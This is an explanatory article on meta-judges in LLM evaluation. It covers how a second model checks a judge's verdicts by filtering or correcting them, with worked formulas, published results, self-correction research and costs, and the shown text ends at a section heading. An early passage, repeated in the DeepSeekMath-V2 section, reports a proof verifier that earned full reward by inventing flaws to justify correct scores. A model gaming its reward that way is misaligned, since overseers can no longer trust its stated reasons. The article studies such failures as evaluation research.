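# Meta-judges in AI evaluation: cost, prompt sensitivity, missed biases, and use alongside human raters

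## What a meta-judge is and where it sits in an evaluation

A meta-judge is a language model that evaluates the verdicts of another language model acting as a judge. The judge scores or compares the outputs of an AI system, such as a chatbot's answers. The meta-judge reads the judge's verdict and the reasons for it, and may accept the verdict, reject it, rank it against others or rewrite it. Researchers use meta-judges to clean up evaluation results and to produce training data for better judges.

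Language models came to be used as judges because open-ended answers are hard to mark by other inexpensive methods. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an output shares with a reference text. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that these metrics often correlate only weakly with human opinion on complex or creative tasks. Human raters handle such tasks better but are slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared the preferences of strong models with those of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. They found agreement of over 80 per cent, about the same as among the experts themselves. An LLM judge receives a prompt with the question, one or more answers and a rubric, which sets out the criteria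 and scale. It returns a verdict (a score, a label or a preference between two answers) and usually a rationale, its written reasons.

The same study found that judges favour some answers because of their place in the prompt, their length, or the fact that the judging model wrote them. Good agreement on everyday chat also does not carry over to hard questions. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (Li, Mohamud and colleagues, 2025) collected verdicts on 350 difficult answer pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively checkable labels. GPT-4o-mini picked the better answer in 62 per cent of the pairs and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Both are small models from 2024, and a stronger judge should do better.

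A judge can also reach the right verdict for false reasons. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to find flaws in mathematical proofs and score the proofs. They saw that the model could earn full reward for a correct score while inventing the flaws that supposedly justified it. Comparing scores with an answer key would never expose this, so a person or a model has to read the rationale.

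### One item through judge and meta-judge

Suppose a coat costs 40 pounds after a 20 per cent discount, and the question is what it cost before. Answer A is a single line giving 50 pounds, which is right because 80 per cent of 50 is 40. Answer B is a paragraph that wrongly adds 20 per cent to 40 and gets 48 pounds. The judge reads the question, the two answers and a rubric for accuracy and clarity. It returns a verdict for B, with the rationale that B explains every step and A explains nothing.

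The meta-judge reads all of this plus the verdict and the rationale, and is instructed to assess the quality of the judging, including whether the rationale is sound and whether the verdict follows from the rubric. It is not given the right answer. If it does the sum, it finds that B is wrong and rejects the verdict. If it shares the judge's bias toward long worked explanations, it accepts the verdict. This is a shared error, a mistake that the judge and meta-judge both make on the same item.

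Checking a judgment may be easier than making one. Shao and colleagues observe that reviewing the flaws a checker reports takes less skill than finding flaws from scratch, and that models learn to do it from fewer examples. This advantage is much smaller when the checker has missed a flaw. In their automated labelling process, only analyses that report a flaw go on to a second check, which they call "meta-verification", and an analysis survives if most of several meta-verifications confirm it. When the first model finds no flaw, the second has nothing to review, so they guard against missed flaws by running the first model many times. The judge of the coat question overlooked B's faulty arithmetic, so a meta-judge would have to find the error itself, which is nearly as hard as the judge's original task.

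### Forms of meta-judging

The simplest kind of meta-judge scores each verdict and discards those that fall short of a threshold. Li and colleagues score verdicts from 1 to 5 on seven criteria and keep those with a weighted average above 4.5. If the verdict on the coat scored low, it would be discarded and the item would have no verdict. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier also gives scores (0, 0.5 or 1), which they used to further train the first model. The average quality score of the first model's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in its proof scores, but the quality scores came from the meta-verifier itself. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which describes training a model for olympiad mathematics, includes a similar prompt that gives 0 if every reported defect is unreasonable and 0.5 if only some are. The prompt is used to generate training examples, and no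 meta-verifier runs when the finished system solves problems.

A meta-judge can instead review a verdict and correct it, which in the coat example would mean returning A with a new rationale. The "meta-critique" prompt in *ScalePRM* (2025), a work on models that check mathematical solutions step by step, comes close to this. The model must decide whether each step's original label was right, which includes looking for errors in steps that the first checker passed. The prompt also includes an instruction to consider how to verify each step without referring to the original verification, a sensible precaution against omissions. Correction keeps every item in the evaluation, but the meta-judge may overwrite a correct verdict.

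The term "LLM-as-a-Meta-Judge" comes from a third arrangement, in which the model compares two verdicts on the same answer. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, had one small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, play every part. It wrote several answers to each prompt and judged each answer 11 times on a five-point rubric. For the answer whose scores varied most, it then compared its own judgments in pairs and named the one that applied the rubric more accurately. Each pair went through in both orders, because the model might prefer whichever judgment came first, and the wins carried weights to offset that habit: if 60 per cent of wins go to the judgment in first place, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place 0.6. From the weighted results Wu and colleagues fitted a rating ε for each judgment, as chess federations do for players, so that the probability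 of judgment m beating judgment n is

e^(ε_m − ε_n) / (1 + e^(ε_m − ε_n)).

The highest- and lowest-rated judgments became a training pair showing better and worse judging. This suits training well, but it is limited as a check on a single evaluation, because comparing two wrong verdicts still ranks one above the other.

*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines two modes for a meta-judge that receives a pool of verdicts from several different models. In "select", the meta-judge picks the best judgment in the pool, which becomes the final verdict. In "conclude", it reads the pool and writes a new verdict. If every judge in the pool preferred the 48-pound answer, "select" could only return that answer, while "conclude" could still return the right one. Both modes resemble ordinary judging. With the original "select" prompt, the meta-judge chose the better answer directly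 instead of choosing the best judgment, so Ma and colleagues had to change the prompt. In "conclude" mode, a meta-judge is hard to distinguish from an additional judge that has read the others' verdicts.

### Juries, debates and answer keys

A jury also involves several models, but they rate the same item independently, without reading each other's reasons, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines their verdicts. Li and colleagues cite work by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge at much lower cost. Li and colleagues also combine the two approaches by having several meta-judges score a verdict and then taking a vote.

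In a debate, the models do read one another's output, but debate differs from meta-judging in which model makes the final decision. In the version that Ma and colleagues tested, a judge gives a verdict, a critic attacks it (the prompt encourages the critic to disagree), and the judge revises or keeps the verdict. After three rounds, the judge's last verdict is final. In meta-judging, the meta-judge makes the final decision and the judge does not reply.

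People also confuse meta-judging with measuring a judge against reference labels (human ratings or objectively checked answers), partly because the latter is usually called "meta-evaluation". Meta-evaluation requires labels and produces a figure for the judge as a whole. For example, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares small, locally run judges with human ratings. A meta-judge is for items that have no labels. By this definition, the "meta-verifier" in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) is not a meta-judge, because it is prompted to grade a proof checker strictly against expert annotations.

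Some authors use "meta-judge" more loosely still. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, such as flattering a user's delusions, and measures how often a model shows it. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. The scores and summaries then go to a "meta-judge", which writes a report on the whole set of tests and rates how diverse the scenarios were. Gupta and colleagues describe no step in which the meta-judge overturns the judge's verdicts. They validated the meta-judge by generating a suite of 50 conversations at different diversity settings and confirming that its ratings followed the settings. They checked the judge against people, who labelled 40 transcripts by hand; the scores of the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs. In *Grounded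 but Not Immune* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in judges that can use tools, the "meta-judge" diagnoses why a biasing cue made a judge change its verdict, for instance because the judge skipped a decisive check that it had run without the cue.

### Measures

Take 100 verdicts by one judge and suppose, for the sake of measurement, that reference labels exist. The figures are invented.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Total |
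|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-judge accepts | 56 | 12 | 68 |
| Meta-judge rejects | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge's base accuracy, *a*, is the share of its verdicts that are right: 70 of 100, or 0.70. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong verdicts that the meta-judge rejects: 18 of 30, or 0.60. The false-alarm rate, *r*, is the share of right verdicts that it rejects: 14 of 70, or 0.20. Coverage is the share of all verdicts that it accepts, here 0.68, and precision is the share of accepted verdicts that are right: 56 of 68, or 0.82. The last two follow from the other three:

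coverage = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

precision = *a*(1 − *r*) / coverage

Li and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because they cared most about keeping wrong verdicts out. Precision needs to be reported with coverage, because a meta-judge that accepted only the easiest items could reach a precision near 1 and be of little use. In the table, precision is 12 points higher than base accuracy, but the meta-judge discarded 32 verdicts, 14 of which were right.

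The meta-judge's decision matches the truth in 74 cases (56 correct acceptances and 18 correct rejections), an agreement of 0.74. That sounds respectable until one notices that a meta-judge which accepted everything would score 0.70. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected if the two sides decided independently at their actual rates,

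κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_e is 0.68 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.572, so κ is 0.168 / 0.428, or about 0.39. The meta-judge that accepts everything has a κ of 0. Researchers also use κ to measure agreement between a judge and a human rater. If each splits its preferences evenly between first and second answers, 80 per cent agreement gives a κ of 0.6.

Another measure, the consistency rate, doesn't require labels. It is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the experimenter changes the prompt in a way meant to trigger a bias, such as by swapping the order of the answers. A judge can score perfectly on this measure and still be wrong, as it would be if it preferred B in the coat example under every wording.

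### The survey's conclusion and its basis

In a January 2026 survey, Silva and colleagues call meta-judging promising but conclude that it raises costs, is sensitive to prompts and detects bias imperfectly. They therefore say it should be "a complement, not a replacement, to careful evaluation". They add that stacking layers of models has limited value, because the models have similar biases and a meta-judge mostly checks internal consistency rather than truth. They consider human judgment essential, especially for subtle or value-laden tasks.

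The survey draws its main results from four studies. Two of them, by Wu and colleagues and by Trivedi and colleagues, use a meta-judge to make training data for a judge, so they give only indirect evidence on whether a second check improves an existing evaluation. Li and colleagues test this directly on the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and Ma and colleagues do so on 919 pairs from two other benchmarks. Their meta-judges were all models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Silva and colleagues describe the JudgeBench answers as human-annotated, but Li and colleagues chose the benchmark because its labels do not depend on human opinion.

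Some parts of the conclusion have more evidence than others. Ma and colleagues tested for bias in controlled experiments. On cost, the survey offers little beyond their remark that running several models is expensive, and on prompt sensitivity it has only one sentence, which refers to their comments on prompt structure. The claim that a meta-judge checks consistency more than truth is argued but not measured. Li and colleagues' data could partly test it, since every wrong verdict that a meta-judge accepts is an error it shares with the original judge.

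## Filtering and correcting verdicts: when a second check helps

When a meta-judge rejects a verdict, the evaluator can discard the verdict (filtering) or replace it (correction). The same meta-judge can improve an evaluation when used for filtering but make it worse when used for correction, which largely explains why published results seem to conflict.

### Two formulas

With base accuracy *a*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *r*, a share *a*(1 − *r*) of all verdicts are right and accepted, and a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) are wrong and accepted. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, but the condition for a gain is easier to see from their ratio:

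right / wrong = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [(1 − *r*) / (1 − *c*)].

The first factor is the ratio before filtering. The second exceeds 1 whenever *c* is greater than *r*, so at any base accuracy, a filter raises precision if the meta-judge rejects wrong verdicts at a higher rate than right ones. A meta-judge that rejects at random has *c* equal to *r* and leaves precision unchanged, however many verdicts it rejects.

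Correction has to meet a harder condition. If verdicts are binary, reversing a wrong one makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong, so

accuracy after correction = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*.

This is higher than *a* only if (1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *ar*, which means that more than half of the rejected verdicts must be wrong. The ratio of the catch rate to the false-alarm rate, *c*/*r*, must therefore exceed *a*/(1 − *a*). That threshold is 1.5 for a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time, 9 for one that is right 90 per cent of the time, and 49 at 98 per cent.

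With *a* = 0.9, *c* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, the judge gets 900 of 1,000 verdicts right, and the meta-judge rejects 90 of the right ones and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. Filtering leaves 810 right verdicts and 50 wrong ones, a precision of about 0.94 at a coverage of 0.86. Correction repairs 50 verdicts and spoils 90, so accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.86. (This accuracy equals the coverage only because *c* is one half.) If the judge is right 60 per cent of the time, correction by the same meta-judge repairs 200 verdicts and spoils 60, so accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.74.

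With these error rates, correction breaks even at a base accuracy of *c*/(*c* + *r*), or 0.83. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models repeated rounds of correction by assuming that the chances of keeping a right answer and of repairing a wrong one stay constant. Accuracy then approaches the break-even value, whether it starts above or below it. In the example, it would fall from 0.90 to 0.86, then 0.844, then 0.838.

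The correction formula assumes that a rejected wrong verdict has only one alternative. On a five-point scale, the meta-judge may replace one wrong score with another, so correction does worse than the formula implies. The filtering formula covers only the remaining verdicts, which are unlikely to be a random sample. If the meta-judge rejects mostly verdicts on hard questions, and one of two chatbots is better at hard questions, the filtered comparison will understate that chatbot's lead even though each remaining verdict is more trustworthy.

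### Li and colleagues' filter

Li and colleagues started with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on the 350 JudgeBench pairs, of which 216, or 61.71 per cent, were right.

People drafted a basic rubric, and GPT-4 expanded it into seven criteria and assigned the weights. Accuracy and logical soundness each count for 0.2, completeness and relevance for 0.15 each, and fairness, clarity and "impactfulness" for 0.1 each. The threshold is 4.5 out of 5, so a verdict that scores 3 for accuracy and 5 for everything else passes with an average of 4.6, while one that scores 4 on every criterion fails. The filter therefore selects partly for presentation, and the share of verdicts it keeps depends on how often a model gives top scores.

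Two meta-judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored the verdicts. Li and colleagues combined their scores in three ways:

- **Weighted average:** the models score independently, and a verdict survives if the average of their scores is above 4.5.
- **Majority vote:** the models score independently, and a verdict survives if more than half of them score it above 4.5.
- **Panel discussion:** the second model reads the first model's assessment before giving its own.

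In the single-agent baseline, GPT-4o-mini reviewed its own verdicts using a one-sentence rubric adapted from Wu and colleagues' work on meta-rewarding. The table gives each method's precision in per cent and the number of questions in each category.

| | Knowledge (154) | Reasoning (98) | Mathematics (56) | Coding (42) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 62.34 | 52.04 | 78.57 | 59.52 | 61.71 |
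| Single-agent baseline | 73.68 | 60.87 | 71.43 | 66.67 | 68.89 |
| Majority vote | 79.07 | 69.23 | 80.00 | 85.71 | 77.26 |
| Weighted average | 75.00 | 70.27 | 78.72 | 85.71 | 75.56 |
| Panel discussion | 71.62 | 68.57 | 80.43 | 75.00 | 72.58 |

The majority vote scored 15.55 percentage points above the raw verdicts and 8.37 above the baseline. Silva and colleagues cite these as gains of over 15 per cent and 8 per cent, but they are percentage points. Discussion did worse than independent scoring overall, and Li and colleagues suggest that the models' opinions converged when they read one another's. Adding a third model to the panel or assigning roles such as "expert" and "critic" lowered precision slightly, and adding a model to summarise the discussion cut it to 65.38 per cent.

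### How well the 77 per cent holds up

The overall figure is the average of the four category figures, weighted by the number of questions in each category before filtering: (154 × 79.07 + 98 × 69.23 + 56 × 80.00 + 42 × 85.71) / 350 = 77.26. It is not the share of surviving verdicts that were right, because a category keeps its full weight even if the filter discarded nearly all of its verdicts.

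Li and colleagues don't report coverage, but their percentages limit what it could have been. A precision of 79.07 per cent on knowledge questions must come from 34 right verdicts out of 43 or 68 out of 86. The only other fraction with a small enough denominator that rounds to that figure is 102 out of 129, which is impossible because the judge had only 96 right knowledge verdicts to begin with. By the same reasoning, the majority vote kept at most 65 reasoning verdicts, 55 in mathematics and 28 in coding. The filter therefore kept at most 234 of the 350 verdicts and discarded at least 116, or about a third.

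The real number was probably lower. With two models, "more than half" means both, so the majority vote kept a verdict only if both models scored it above 4.5. The average of two such scores is also above 4.5, so on the same set of scores the majority vote cannot keep a verdict that the weighted average discards. The percentages show that the weighted average kept exactly 37 reasoning verdicts and 47 mathematics verdicts. If Li and colleagues applied both rules to one set of scores, the majority vote kept at most 26 of those reasoning verdicts and 45 of those mathematics verdicts, and at most 185 verdicts in all, or 53 per cent.

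The unusual weighting matters little. For all the counts that fit the percentages, between about 74 and 80 per cent of the surviving verdicts were right, well above the raw 61.71 per cent. The choice of models is a bigger concern. Li and colleagues picked GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they had done best as single meta-judges on these 350 verdicts, and then tested the pair on the same verdicts. Some of the advantage over the baseline may therefore be luck. The category results are also imprecise. Even if the filter kept 28 coding verdicts, 24 of them right, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 69 to 94 per cent.

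Mathematics is the exception to the general improvement. The baseline lowered precision from 78.57 to 71.43 per cent, so GPT-4o-mini must have rejected right verdicts at a higher rate than wrong ones. The weighted average avoided this loss but gained almost nothing. The weighted average's exact counts are known for reasoning and mathematics, which is enough to calculate both error rates. If none of the rejected verdicts was a tie, the counts also give the accuracy that would have resulted from reversing those verdicts instead of discarding them.

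| Weighted average | Reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts kept | 26 of 51 | 37 of 44 |
| Wrong verdicts kept | 11 of 47 | 10 of 12 |
| Catch rate *c* | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| False-alarm rate *r* | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy before checking | 52.0% | 78.6% |
| Precision after filtering | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| Accuracy if reversed | 63.3% | 69.6% |

On reasoning questions, the judge was barely better than chance and the meta-judges caught most of its errors, so either filtering out or reversing the verdicts they rejected would have helped. However, filtering also discarded nearly half of the correct verdicts. On mathematics questions, the judge was much better, and the meta-judges caught only 2 of its 12 errors. Filtering made no real difference there, and reversing the rejected verdicts would have lowered accuracy by 9 points.

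An evaluator can't tell from precision alone which of these situations applies. For the majority vote on knowledge questions, the raw accuracy was 62.3 per cent, and the published precision of 79.07 per cent is consistent with the filter having kept either 86 verdicts or 43. If it kept 86, most of those it rejected were wrong, and reversing them would have raised accuracy to 70.1 per cent. If it kept 43, most of the rejected ones were right, and reversing them would have lowered accuracy to 53.9 per cent.

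### A second judge that overwrites the first

Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested correction in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* and got a poor result. They assembled 534 items in eight sets, most of them about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, promotes illegal activity or gives away personal information. One human annotator labelled every item. The judges gave binary verdicts, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", with a short explanation.

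The second-level test used verdicts from six models, each with three different judging prompts, and had each model review its own output. The reviewer received the original task and the judge's full answer, but the prompt described the answer as the work of "an LLM judge", not the model's own. The reviewer then classified the judgment as correct or not correct, and supplied a new explanation and verdict only if it was not correct. The required format puts the decision first, so the written output contains no reasoning before it.

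Nearly all 18 combinations of model and prompt got worse. The few exceptions, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash with a prompt that lists detailed criteria, improved minimally. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma2 9B, two of the smaller models, lost the most. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost an average of 0.01 in F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of items a judge flags that are actually bad with the share of all bad items it flags. Biskupski and Kleber conclude that second-level judges are "largely ineffective".

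A loss of 0.01 is about five verdicts in 534, and could be chance in any one model. Almost every combination moved in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of a real loss, although all of them judged the same items. The correction formula also gives reason to expect losses. GPT-4o's best F1 as a first judge was 0.96, or roughly 96 right verdicts in 100, since the two labels are about equally common in these sets. If the reviewer mistakenly overturns just 2 per cent of the right verdicts, it has to correct nearly half of the 4 wrong ones to break even. It may be unable to correct some of them. Biskupski and Kleber found that GPT-4o's few inadequate explanations came from reading the task differently from the annotator, and a second copy of GPT-4o would probably read it the same way as the first.

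The two studies are therefore compatible. Li and colleagues discarded rejected verdicts, while Biskupski and Kleber overwrote them. Li and colleagues also started from a judge that was right 62 per cent of the time on hard questions, whereas Biskupski and Kleber's judges were right far more often on easier tasks. The checks differed too, since Li and colleagues kept only verdicts that two different models approved, and Biskupski and Kleber had each model check itself. A reviewer that makes a judge worse by overwriting its verdicts could still have made a good filter, so Biskupski and Kleber's result is not evidence against filtering.

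A second check also helps less when a model reviews its own verdicts, as another of Li and colleagues' experiments shows. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did this, precision, the share of accepted verdicts that were right, rose only from 50.29 to 51.76 per cent. The percentages imply that in knowledge, mathematics and coding it kept all 124 right verdicts and rejected only 8 of 128 wrong ones. GPT-4o, checking the same model's verdicts with a fuller rubric, reached 67.77 per cent but discarded at least 109 of the 350 verdicts. Because the rubric changed along with the model, the improvement can't all be credited to GPT-4o's greater ability.

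All the models in these experiments date from 2024. A newer model may be a better meta-judge, but it is also likely to be a better judge, which leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts to overturn by mistake. If base accuracy rises from 90 to 98 per cent, the ratio of catch rate to false-alarm rate needed to break even rises more than fivefold.

### Evidence from self-correction

Biskupski and Kleber connect their result to research on self-correction, in which a model revises its own answer. They cite *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), who had models answer a question, review their answer and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had fallen from 95.5 to 89.0 per cent. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8 to 41.8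 per cent. Huang and colleagues think the wrong options often look relevant, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. They also suggest that a model already gives its best answer to a good first prompt, and that a second prompt without new information mostly distracts it.

Earlier work had reported gains from correction, but some experimenters had used the answer key to stop correcting once an answer was right. This sets the false-alarm rate to zero, so correction can do no harm. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent. Without the key, it fell to 74.7 per cent.

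Gains from a second check can also come from a weak first prompt. On a writing task with set constraints, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction with an earlier study's prompts raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. When a meta-judge improves a judge's verdicts, evaluators should likewise check whether a better judging prompt would improve them as much.

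Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured how often a model keeps a right answer and how often it corrects a wrong one, and derived the correction formula from these two rates. For yes/no questions, the rates are 1 − *r* and *c*. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen2.5-72B corrected nearly the same share of their errors, 40.6 and 41.5 per cent. But GPT-4 Turbo started with more right answers and changed 12.2 per cent of them to wrong ones, against 6.1 per cent for Qwen, so revision lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy while greatly improving Qwen's.

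Zhang (2026) studied 29 open-weight models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Some models gained a lot. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent on GSM8K, even though it changed 19 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. Its starting score looks suspiciously low, because Yang and colleagues measured 71.0 per cent for the older Llama3-8B on the same benchmark, so much of the gain may be recovery from a poor first attempt.

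Yes/no questions also allow a direct comparison of correction and filtering, because changing an answer amounts to rejecting it. We can then measure how accurate the unchanged answers are. The last two columns are calculated from the counts and rates that Zhang and Yang and colleagues published for BoolQ.

| Model (source) | First answers right | Right after revision | Right among unchanged answers | Share unchanged |
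|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B (Zhang) | 89.3% | 88.2% | 92.4% | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Yang and colleagues) | 80.5% | 78.6% | 85.9% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Yang and colleagues) | 65.5% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 82% |

For the first two models, accepting the revisions lowers accuracy, while setting aside the questions on which the model changed its answer raises it. For Qwen, accepting the revisions is better than setting those questions aside, because accuracy is about the same and every question still gets an answer.

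The wording of the second prompt can favour one use over the other. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B three different review prompts. One that urged it to look for errors repaired 62.3 per cent of its wrong BoolQ answers but overturned 45.4 per cent of the right ones, and accuracy dropped from 62.3 to about 57.5 per cent. Asking the question again raised accuracy to 64.8 per cent. As a filter, the error-seeking prompt would have been the most precise of the three, at about 70 per cent against 67 for asking again, but it would have kept only 48 per cent of the answers instead of 80. An evaluator who can afford to discard many verdicts can tolerate a suspicious meta-judge as a filter, but letting it overwrite verdicts is dangerous.

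To revise only the answers that revision was likely to improve, Zhang trained classifiers on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8 to 72.3 per cent, while selective revision raised it to 86.0. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on causal reasoning, always revising raised accuracy from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent, but selective revision achieved none of that gain. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every classifier's test data was independent of its training data.

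It is less clear how these rates change as models improve. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, which is separate from the meta-judge study, Li (2026) found that GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8 per cent of its errors on harder school mathematics, while a more accurate DeepSeek model repaired only 16.7 per cent. Li proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. But the DeepSeek model was right on 94 per cent of 500 problems, so its rate is based on only about 30 errors, of which it repaired five.

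Self-correction is an imperfect stand-in for meta-judging. A meta-judge reads a verdict on work it didn't produce, and it can be a different model from the judge. The difference may matter, because models seem worse at correcting their own errors than the same errors from an outside source. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites work by Tsui, who named this gap the "self-correction blind spot" and reduced it by adding the word "Wait" to the prompt. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) warns that success with outside feedback, including feedback from other models, doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

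### A meta-verifier trained on expert scores

Shao and colleagues trained a model specifically as a meta-judge, whereas the meta-judges discussed so far were general models with a prompt. It checks another model, the verifier, which scores each proof as 0, 0.5 or 1. To train the verifier, they collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. The verifier's reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ is its own score and *s* the mathematician's. Because this reward depended only on the scores, the verifier could earn it in full even if it invented flaws in the proof.

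To close the gap, mathematicians also scored the verifier's analyses for quality, and Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores. They then retrained the verifier with the reward

R = R_format × R_score × R_meta,

where R_format checks the layout, R_score is the earlier reward and R_meta is the meta-verifier's quality score. Because the terms multiply, an analysis that reaches the right score entirely through invented flaws should earn nothing. In the terms of this section, the retraining improved the rationales and left *a* where it was.

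Shao and colleagues instruct the meta-verifier that it need not solve the problem, and that it should treat an analysis reporting no defects as reasonable even if the proof contains obvious errors. By design, it therefore catches none of the flaws the verifier misses, so they run the verifier several times on each proof.

Repeated runs catch more real flaws but also raise more false alarms, which the meta-verifier is there to remove. Suppose, for illustration, that a single run finds a real flaw 30 per cent of the time and reports a nonexistent flaw in a sound proof 10 per cent of the time. If the runs are independent, eight of them will find the real flaw at least once in 94 per cent of flawed proofs, but they will also report at least one nonexistent flaw in 57 per cent of sound proofs. Splitting the work between repeated runs and a meta-verifier is better than asking one reviewer to look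 for every kind of mistake.

The automatic labelling process also doesn't have to label every proof. A proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it if meta-verification confirms enough of the analyses with that score. It receives full marks if no analysis identifies a legitimate flaw. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or send them to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels "aligned well" with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no agreement rate.

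The finished system, DeepSeekMath-V2, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Experts marked the proofs. These results show that a system trained this way can work very well, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed, because Shao and colleagues report no version trained without it.

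## What the extra layer costs

A meta-judge reads everything the judge read, plus the verdict and the rationale, so checking a judgment usually costs a little more than making it. A filter with two meta-judges, like the one Li and colleagues built, costs about two and a half times as much as the judging. The cost is often small in absolute terms, and collecting the human labels needed to test whether the meta-judges work can cost more than running them.

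### Calls and tokens

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, and output costs more than input. With *p* for the price per token and *T* for the number of tokens, one call costs

*p*_in × *T*_in + *p*_out × *T*_out.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Suppose a judge reads 2,500 tokens (the question, two answers and a rubric) and writes 400. The call costs $0.0135. A meta-judge that reads the same 2,500 tokens, the judge's 400 and another 700 of its own criteria, and also writes 400, costs $0.0168, about a quarter more than the judge's call. The example is realistic for a large model, because *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a comparison of judges on accuracy, price and speed, gives $12.18 per 1,000 judgments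 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or $0.0122 each.

Li and colleagues give a formula for each of their designs:

- **Models working alone:** Σ cost_i, the sum of the costs of the individual meta-judges.
- **Discussion:** 2 × Σ cost_i.
- **Discussion with a summariser:** 2 × Σ cost_i + cost_sum.

The doubling assumes that every model assesses the verdict twice. If each model assessed it only once, with the first model's assessment included in the second's prompt, discussion would add about 400 input tokens, or $0.0012. The table applies the formulas to 10,000 items and two meta-judges. Its last column adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning to every call.

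| | No reasoning | 2,000 reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| Judging once | $135 | $435 |
| Two meta-judges working alone | $336 | $936 |
| Two meta-judges with discussion | $672 | $1,872 |
| Discussion with a summariser | $864 | $2,364 |

Precision fell as Li and colleagues' designs became more expensive. The choice of model affects cost more than the design does. With GPT-5.4 nano, which Lail and Markham list at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens, judging the 10,000 items without reasoning costs about $10, and using two meta-judges costs about $24.

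Designs that pool several verdicts cost more. In Ma and colleagues' "select" and "conclude" modes, the meta-judge needs a verdict from every judge in the pool, and its input grows with each one. Four judges and a meta-judge cost about $0.074 per item in this example, 5.5 times as much as one judgment. The three-round debate in Ma and colleagues' work takes seven calls, one to open and two in each round.

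Ranking verdicts against one another is the most expensive arrangement. Comparing every pair of *n* verdicts in both orders takes *n*(*n* − 1) calls. Wu and colleagues' training method uses 11 judgments per answer, so comparing them all this way would take 110 calls. At Sonnet prices, those calls would cost about $2 per answer, compared with $0.15 for the judgments themselves.

Caching can make rereading cheaper, because many providers charge less for input that repeats the start of a recent prompt. The saving depends on how the meta-judge's prompt begins and on whether the meta-judge is the same model as the judge. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) calculates costs from the usage that providers recorded for each call, pricing cached tokens separately and applying the full price wherever a provider reports no cache hits.

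### Reasoning tokens and long transcripts

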